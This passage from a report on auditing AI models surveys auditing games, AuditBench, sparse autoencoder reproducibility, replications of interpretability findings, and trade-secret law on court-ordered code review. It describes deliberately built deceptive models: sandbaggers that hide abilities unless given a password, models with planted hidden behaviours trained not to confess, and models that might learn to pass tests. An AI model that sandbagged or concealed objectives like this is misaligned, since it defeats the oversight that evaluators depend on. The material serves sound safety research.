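Later work on the same game suggests that access to the training data made most of the difference. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test of a new white-box tool on the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool consists of two networks, one that describes activations in plain text and one that tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that AI agents using the tool without the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, four to five times as often as the baselines. Dubach adds that with the training data, a plain keyword search finds the problem in seconds. Reading activations clearly helped,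 but an auditor would do much better to ask for the training data.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) used fine-tuning access to audit a target model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It trained a small add-on that gives the model a second, "honest" persona to review its answers. The persona detected the reward hacking and identified the bias involved. Without the add-on, the model detected none of the reward hacking when asked to review itself.

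In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' job harder by including innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In the final game, a red team of three or four people prepared two models that did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three innocent models. The team could give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

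A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Prompting failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model. Probes correctly identified one sandbagger, but the distracting habits caused false positives, and the blue team could not reliably tell which readings to trust.

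The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half. Even so, training was the most useful form of access. Training on one correct worked example from the relevant test could restore a sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

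A company that only wants to know what its model can do may not need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct examples before measuring its dangerous abilities, which removes the sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it. This fits what Casper and colleagues expected of fine-tuning, though models whose abilities are locked behind a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a trial game, which is too few to provide reliable error rates.

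### When white-box tools did not help

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can. A black-box agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then compared 13 sets of tools on 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

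Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted every behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One had the model imitate unrevealing answers, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write about 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, and the team ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

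| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

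Without the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. All three count as black-box, but they need more control over the input than a chat window provides. A company could withhold that control from outsiders, leaving them with only the access described in the first row.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the harsher training. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and were then penalised for confessing. On these, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

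Individual cases help explain this. One model argued against regulating AI, and the agent found this behaviour in only 1 run of 16. It succeeded in 8 runs with the autoencoder that Goodfire had released for Llama, which showed features about regulation. It succeeded in 14 with another white-box tool, which describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box techniques. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

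So the scores measure the agent's skill as well as the tools, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Better tools can also change the ranking, as happened within months. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on trained to make a model report behaviours it has learned. The add-on did better on AuditBench than every earlier black-box or white-box method, and with it 50 of the 56 models gave a correct report at least some of the time. To use it, an auditor needs to be able to attach newly trained weights to the target model. The earlier white-box results therefore show the limits of particular tools more than the limits of access.

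Some of the test models may also not reliably show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

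*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability tools work depends strongly on how researchers trained the test model. The behaviours in these games also come from narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a tool that helps find them would help with behaviour that arises naturally.

### When asking the model is enough

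Black-box methods may score well in these comparisons partly because the model's own explanations reveal how it makes decisions. *Pando* (2026) tested this by building models whose explanations were faithful, misleading or missing, and giving each method the same questions and answers to work from. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When they were misleading or missing, some white-box methods helped, especially one that uses gradients to estimate which parts of the input influenced the decision.

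*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted clinical biases. The black-box auditor did better the more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, with a correlation of 0.79. This is a problem for black-box audits because auditors worry most about models that would conceal their reasons.

In AuditBench, however, white-box tools did worst on the models trained hardest not to confess. Auditors may need to look inside such a model, but the tools they have won't necessarily work on it.

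Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour. The sandbagging game supports "not sufficient", because the blue team could see the activations and train the models and still accused harmless ones. But "necessary" is too strong as a general rule. An auditor measuring a fairness gap should usually ask for more queries before asking for access to hidden layers, provided the company reports the model's real answers. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has much more to gain from the training data and permission to fine-tune, whatever terms the company offers. Casper and colleagues also say that auditors should disclose their access and methods, and the experiments strongly support this. A finding of no hidden objective means little if readers don't know whether the auditor had a chat window or the training data.

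Outside-the-box material can also improve an audit without changing its result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A score for how well the agent's test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which the tested models cheated didn't change significantly. The greater realism makes the measured cheating rate more believable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

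## Whether results from open interpretability tools can be reproduced

Anyone can check an open tool's results by reproducing or replicating them. Reproduction means getting the same result from the original code, data and model, while replication means testing the finding with new code, data or models. If a detector's published script prints a score of 95% for everyone who runs it, the result is reproducible, but the detector could still fail on another model, or the script could contain a mistake that every rerun repeats.

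Much of the evidence on open tools concerns sparse autoencoders, because researchers have published hundreds of them. Many checks of these autoencoders have produced unfavorable results.

### How chance enters the training of an autoencoder

A "seed", usually a short integer, determines the random starting values of the encoder and decoder. The training software then runs a large body of text through the target model, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts the autoencoder batch by batch to reduce the loss given earlier, the reconstruction error plus β times a sparsity penalty. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a "TopK" rule, which keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

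The researcher chooses the text, the number of tokens, the width (how many features the autoencoder has) and either β or k. The random seed can also affect which features training finds, because this loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and different starting points can lead to different ones. If a model had one true set of features and training always found it, a new seed would only change their order.

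### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. A matching algorithm paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

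Only 42% of the features matched between autoencoders trained with different random seeds. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of features found in only one, but with nine seeds on Pythia that share was still about 35%. Wider autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

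Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no similar feature. So if an auditor finds no feature about concealment in one autoencoder, an autoencoder trained with a different seed might still have one.

Gemma Scope's trained weights were public, but Paulo and Belrose had to learn from Google DeepMind's team, in private communication, that all of its autoencoders had started from the same seed. Another group had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depends on the shared seed.

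Later work makes the instability look less serious in some settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, and most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same region into different features.

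The share of stable features can depend heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable after a billion training tokens when k was 64, and 56% when k was 128, but almost none when k was 256. Statistics from a single training run also predicted which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869 at k = 64. A developer could therefore publish a rough stability estimate for each feature without training dozens of copies.

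Reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether another training run would find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on five million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. But only 2% of its features strictly matched those in the reference, and training on 50 million tokens raised the share to 29%. A company that reported only the reconstruction score could therefore make an autoencoder look finished when another run would produce almost entirely different features.

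### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A feature can also be stable and easy to label without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on them in the usual way. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features per autoencoder and had to use each label to tell the feature's real activations from false ones.

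In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the team fed a trained model new random numbers for every word, even when a word was repeated. Scores fell to around chance, which shows that the scoring method can at least recognise meaningless features.

The likely explanation is that text has a lot of structure of its own, which a random network scrambles but doesn't destroy. A feature that is active whenever the word "lion" appears is easy to label, whether or not the network has learned anything about lions. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found a difference that the standard scores don't capture. Features in random networks responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens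 in later layers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the autoencoder's feature directions or activation patterns at random values and left the target model unchanged. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's behaviour.

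A company with a closed autoencoder could truthfully report an interpretability score of 0.90, and outsiders without a random baseline for comparison might take it as strong evidence that the tool reveals the model's reasoning. If the autoencoder is open, anyone can train the baseline and see that the score is weak evidence of this.

### SAEBench and the reliability of its scores

Researchers used to compare autoencoders mainly by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, released eight tests and more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight tests.

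In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, then audited the tests themselves. The simplest check was to run the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed. One test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features linked to one concept and measures whether this harms detection of that concept more than detection of others. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094, and two single scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise caused by the seed.

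This test had another problem, which it shared with a test called spurious correlation removal. In some settings, scores on both fell as training went on, so a barely trained autoencoder looked better than a finished one. Chanin advises against using either test, but Ghosh and colleagues still reported both scores five months later. Matryoshka had done best on five tests, including these two, so part of the evidence for that design is now weaker.

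Chanin also trained four close variants of one autoencoder, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable of the remaining tests looks for known concepts in 113 datasets, up from five in the original version.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

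Google DeepMind had published Gemma Scope and invested heavily in autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team reported in a post how well autoencoders performed on the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

The team used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different sources for the final test. The test set contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wording added to a harmful request to get it past the model's safety training. It also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to do better on this test set than an ordinary probe, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

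Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data well. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of these results and partly because other groups had reported similar ones.

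The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of its features, which responded to question marks, separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe's results too, since the probe could otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

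Outsiders can't reproduce this experiment exactly, because the final test set included some of Google's internal chat data, but they can replicate it with other data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and also found that simple methods could match autoencoders, even at spotting faulty data. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent.

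### Circuit tracing and planned rhymes

Findings about a closed model are harder to replicate, because outsiders have to use a different model as well as different code. Anthropic developed circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a closed transcoder with 30 million features. In May 2025 Anthropic released a version for open models, built mostly by participants in its fellowship programme together with the research group Decode. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions.

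In a joint review by five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers report that new versions of the method reproduced many of the original findings and produced mostly sensible graphs. Anthropic, which developed the method, was one of the five, so this is partly its own assessment. The mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were small, and parts of many graphs remained unexplained. The graphs can also mislead about how a model works in general. For example, other research suggests that language models add numbers by representing them on a kind of helix, but the graphs for addition show something closer to a lookup table.

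One of the most striking findings, that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, has been reproduced less successfully. Anthropic's researchers have good evidence for it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing the features there changed the rhyme, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

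In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, and weakening its "accountant" features made the choice worse. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Ameisen works at Anthropic.

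*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the rhyme result more directly on four smaller open models. Steering worked at only one place in each prompt, as it had in Haiku, but that place was right before the rhyming word or one token earlier, never the line break. A model that improvises would also be expected to show an effect there.

Jacopin then injected a word at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. The last test used no transcoder. Jacopin replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

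*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) had earlier described a result of this kind as an independent replication, while noting that the effect was at the end of the prompt rather than the line break. The result replicated the pattern of a single effective location, but not the part of the original finding that suggests planning.

These results don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku. By Jacopin's estimate, the models Jacopin tested are at least hundreds of times smaller than Haiku, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size. The open transcoders are also much narrower than Anthropic's, and Jacopin had to find the features by a different method. An outsider can't distinguish between these explanations without access to Haiku's activations.

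A fuller description of the original experiment would have made it easier to reproduce. Anthropic did not report how strongly it had changed the features, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's setups. In one setup, injecting a different feature for the new rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

### Introspection in open models

Another Anthropic finding has been reproduced more successfully. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a Claude model and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said yes and named the concept.

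In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tried a stricter version on an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) followed the original method more closely and used Gemma 3 27B, among other models. The table compares how often the models said yes with and without an injection.

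| Model and setting | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 32B, after a text on how introspection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |

The right-hand column matters because the untrained version (last row) output "yes" as often as Qwen did at its best, but did so whether or not anything had happened.

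The basic effect exists outside Claude, but it depends heavily on the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the text that helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Open models also allowed an experiment that outsiders could not have done on Claude. OLMo's developers publish snapshots from different stages of training, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used them to trace the ability to a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

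Researchers still disagree about what the effect means. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is odd but can't reliably identify what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes this position as the closest to its own critique. Qwen's results on this point were mixed. In its best setting, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

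An injection might also simply make a model more inclined to say yes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) discusses this objection, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses it by having the model choose among ten possible positions for the injection or "none", so that a general tendency to agree doesn't help the model answer correctly.

### Old models, faulty code and withdrawn services

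The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, but interpretability research often uses much older models, such as GPT-2 from 2019 and Pythia from 2023. Neuronpedia now hosts autoencoders for newer models: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. Karvonen and colleagues found that several SAEBench tests gave substantially different patterns even between two small models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, so it would be risky to assume that such results carry over to a current Claude or GPT.

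Maintenance often depends on a few people. Chanin alone trained the autoencoders that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the smaller Olmo 3. If volunteers like Chanin stop this work, the old files will still be available, but there may be nobody to fix them or adapt them to new models.

Publishing code allows others to find errors in it, but the errors can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody looks. Jacopin found that some of the code behind an earlier analysis had read activations from the wrong point in the model, so the analysis reported active rhyme features where the activations at the correct point were exactly zero. In another comparison, one type of transcoder seemed to have no effect until Jacopin corrected the rule for choosing features. Cooney and colleagues similarly found the threshold error in Apollo's deception probe by checking the available code.

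AI agents may make it less work to check whether results can be reproduced. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that runs the code behind interpretability research and checks whether the results are within 5% of those reported. *Mechanist* (2026) had agents reproduce 16 recent papers. On safety papers, human judges gave its system 67.4% for reliability and Claude Code 48.2%, so a failed reproduction may well be due to the agent's error rather than a flaw in the paper.

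The last risk is that a company turns off a hosted tool or model. Researchers whose scripts relied on Goodfire's deprecated Ember interface may not be able to rerun them unchanged, but they can rebuild most of the setup on their own hardware with the released autoencoders.

Results from the retired Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to reproduce, because Anthropic kept its autoencoders private. Before the model was retired, outsiders could at least question it and check whether its answers fitted the published features. Now only Anthropic could repeat the work, if it has kept the files. Jacopin's experiments, by contrast, used downloaded models and transcoders on a single consumer graphics card, and the code and data are published, so anyone who keeps copies can run them again whatever happens to the companies involved.

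## Trade secret law, and what courts have ordered

Trade secret law lets companies sue people who take or leak confidential information, so Anthropic could have sued anyone who copied its private Claude autoencoders without permission. The law doesn't settle whether a court can make a company show that information to an expert. Judges have mostly dealt with that question in cases about breath tests, DNA software and programs that score people.

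### The legal test

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Dubey (2026) writes in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that the Directive gave the member states their first common definition.

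The American test is almost the same. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. The definition in the U.S. Code covers all kinds of scientific and technical information, including methods, programs and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and it must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

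A detector's weights, training examples and threshold could all qualify as trade secrets. So could a list of the lies it missed, since a rival could learn from the list which approaches fail. A company can therefore claim secrecy for the evidence an auditor most needs and, separately, for the weights of the target model. It can't claim secrecy for a method it has already published. Showing a trade secret to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement doesn't forfeit it, because such agreements are among the usual "reasonable steps" to keep information secret.

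### What outsiders and employees may do

A researcher who independently builds a detector with the same design has not violated trade secret law. The European Union also allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product they lawfully possess, unless a contract or other valid legal duty prevents them. The U.S. Code likewise excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from the "improper means" of getting a secret.

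In practice, contracts take away much of the freedom to reverse engineer. Goodfire's terms for Silico forbid it, and the customer of a hosted tool may never get a copy to take apart. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, explains that employees who change jobs can take their general skills with them. A researcher could therefore train new probes for a new employer but not bring the old weights.

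The EU Directive protects whistleblowers more broadly than the American statute does. European courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, or who was exercising freedom of expression, including freedom of the press. The Directive leaves in place any law that requires companies to give information to public authorities, which have their own confidentiality duties.

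The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, or in a sealed court filing. It doesn't cover a researcher who gives code to a journalist, or one who thinks a safety claim is misleading but doesn't suspect a violation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills this gap by protecting employees in safety roles who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger doesn't involve a violation.

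### Three reasons for secrecy

When a company calls a tool "proprietary", it may be worried about copying, evasion or training, and each calls for a different remedy.

If the company fears that rivals will copy the tool, it can show the tool to experts who have no stake in a competing product. It can also seek a patent, which protects a method even after its owner has published it.

If the company fears that attackers will evade the tool, excluding competitors doesn't help much. Anyone who knows which requests a weapons classifier misses can use them, whether or not they work for a competitor. The company has good reason to restrict the exact weights, the threshold and the missed examples to people it trusts, at least until it replaces the classifier. It can still publish the error rates, which are of little use to an attacker.

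The company may also fear that the questions or the detector's scores will get into a model's training and that the model will learn to pass the test. Publishing the questions adds to this risk, but letting an expert read them in a locked room does not. Keeping outsiders away can't solve the problem, because the company itself trains the model. Outsiders need evidence that the company kept the test out of that training.

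All three concerns arise with the raw reasoning of AI models, the long working that many models write before they answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the raw text, partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor the reasoning for signs of problems. Rivals could train their own models on the raw text, and attackers could use it to study how the model decides whether to refuse a request. A company that displays the reasoning to customers might also train it to look acceptable, which would make it less useful for monitoring.

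These are decent reasons not to show raw reasoning to every customer, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an evaluator who reads a few thousand transcripts on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. That many transcripts would be of little use for training a rival model, and the company doesn't need to make the reasoning presentable for an evaluator.

### Breath tests: one serious bug

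In the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), twenty defendants challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine that police used on suspected drunk drivers. They wanted to examine its source code, the human-readable text of the program. Draeger, the manufacturer, refused to disclose the code under any circumstances and at first declined to join the case. The retired judge who ran the hearings concluded that he could count this refusal against the machine, but after four months of testimony he found the machine reliable.

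Draeger then joined the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a code review by an independent software company. The two sides couldn't agree on a company, so each hired its own. According to the court, the two reports reached different conclusions.

The reviewers found one bug that could produce a wrong result. The machine normally takes two breath samples, and a third if the first two differ too much. With three samples, a buffer overflow (the program writing data past the end of the space reserved for it) could make the printout show the wrong final alcohol level. The reviewers also found that a function meant to shut the machine down after a catastrophic error had been switched off. The defendants' expert alleged thousands of other errors, which the court dismissed as matters of style or theory.

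The court accepted the machine but ordered corrections to Draeger's software and told the state to recalculate every result based on three samples. The state could recalculate them because the printouts also listed each measurement correctly. An AI company could correct its past results in the same way if it had kept raw detector scores and not just a list of alarms. The court also required future printouts to show the software version and required the state to give detailed public notice of any changes.

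The code review couldn't catch calibration errors, which can put breath test results in doubt even when the software works correctly. In a later case, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered more than 20,000 breath tests from machines that a police sergeant might not have calibrated properly.

### DNA software: the Pickett case

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division, concerned TrueAllele, a secret program that analyses DNA samples too small or mixed for traditional methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations: that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample, or that an unrelated person did. Prosecutors in a murder case used it to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code, bug reports, change logs and testing records.

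Mark Perlin, co-founder of TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution and opposed the request. By 2019 he had shown the code to only one other person, according to Murphy (2024). Perlin pointed to more than 30 validation studies. The judges counted 36, seven of them published in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those seven and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a campaign group that filed a brief, noted that all the cited studies predated the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett.

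The judges ordered disclosure of the source code under a protective order, writing that "Hiding the source code is not the answer." Eighteen courts had already refused to let outsiders evaluate the code, but the judges were not persuaded by those rulings because they relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on studies that never examined the code.

One of the judges' examples was weaker than they suggested. They wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix, a rival program, after its developers were forced to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) replied that code review had found none of its 14 known errors. Odd results had exposed three, and users or the developers had found the other 11 by recalculating intermediate values separately. Many pages later, the judges acknowledged that testing had revealed STRmix's errors first.

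The judges had a better example in the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. An outside review of its code found that it silently dropped some DNA locations from its calculation, which neither the published descriptions nor the validation studies had revealed. The medical examiner later phased out the tool.

### How a protective order works

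Under a protective order, a judge lets named people see confidential material for one case and can punish them if they leak it. For software, the procedure is usually roughly as follows.

1. The defence lists the material it wants, and its expert explains why each part matters. Pickett's team asked for the exact version of TrueAllele used in the case and everything needed to run it.
2. The company shows that the material is secret. In New Jersey, the defence must then show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, what safeguards are available, and anything unusual about the case.
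3. The judge decides who may see the material. Experts with a commercial interest in a competing product are normally excluded, and the others agree to use what they learn only for the case.
4. The company puts the code on a computer with no network connection. The expert reads it and, if the order allows, builds and runs the program to test it.
5. The expert copies short excerpts into a report, which the lawyers file under seal. The judge and the other side's experts can read it, but the public can't.
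6. The judge keeps the power to enforce the order. Anyone who breaks it risks contempt of court, and lawyers also risk professional discipline.

The terms of the inspection determine whether it is useful. The table compares the agreement Cybergenetics first offered in *Pickett* with the order the defence proposed.

| Term | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | By hand, then surrendered to the company | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the report |
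| Software | Viewing only | Any software needed for the inspection |
| Excluded experts | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product | Anyone with a commercial or employment interest in one |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

Cybergenetics later dropped its demand for the notes, but the expert still couldn't run the code. Perlin had estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. The judges took this as evidence that a supervised visit with pen and paper would not be enough. They also knew of no other protective order with an automatic penalty like the company's.

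In an AI case, the "research" clause in the company's offer would exclude nearly everyone who can evaluate an interpretability tool, because most of them are researchers who build similar tools.

*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (New Jersey Superior Court, 2025) shows that even a reasonable order can fail in practice. Nathaniel Adams, who had also been Pickett's expert, spent three days inspecting STRmix's code in November 2022. He expected a version he could run but couldn't build one, partly because he lacked a licence file. He therefore couldn't confirm that the code he read had produced the evidence. It remained unclear what help he had asked the company for.

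After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge found STRmix reliable and admitted the evidence. He criticised the defence's computer scientists for calling a full review essential without completing one. Future orders could prevent this problem by requiring the company to supply a working copy of the software and prove that it matches the version used in the case.

Protective orders also leave the public knowing very little. In an earlier case in Washington State, Adams testified that he had learned important things from STRmix's code that he could not have learned elsewhere, but the order prevented him from saying exactly what they were.

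### Should companies have a right to refuse?

Many American states have a trade secret privilege, which lets owners refuse to reveal a secret in court. New Jersey's doesn't apply if secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". In 2018 Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued that criminal courts should not recognise such a privilege. Judges can already reject requests for irrelevant material and issue protective orders for the rest. The privilege therefore mainly affects relevant evidence that a judge could have protected, which is the evidence a defendant most needs.

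Wexler also argued that trade secret law exists to stop unfair competition, and that a defendant's lawyers are rarely business rivals. She thought it wrong to give companies more protection than other people get when a court orders them to disclose private information. The *Pickett* judges reasoned similarly but kept the privilege and required the defence to show a need.

The developers reply that leaks can't be undone and that reading code is a poor way to find out whether a program works. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for TrueAllele's code. Cybergenetics has published its method and lets defence experts test the program online. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* argues for judging software by testing it, and says the company has let defence experts review the code in the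 past.

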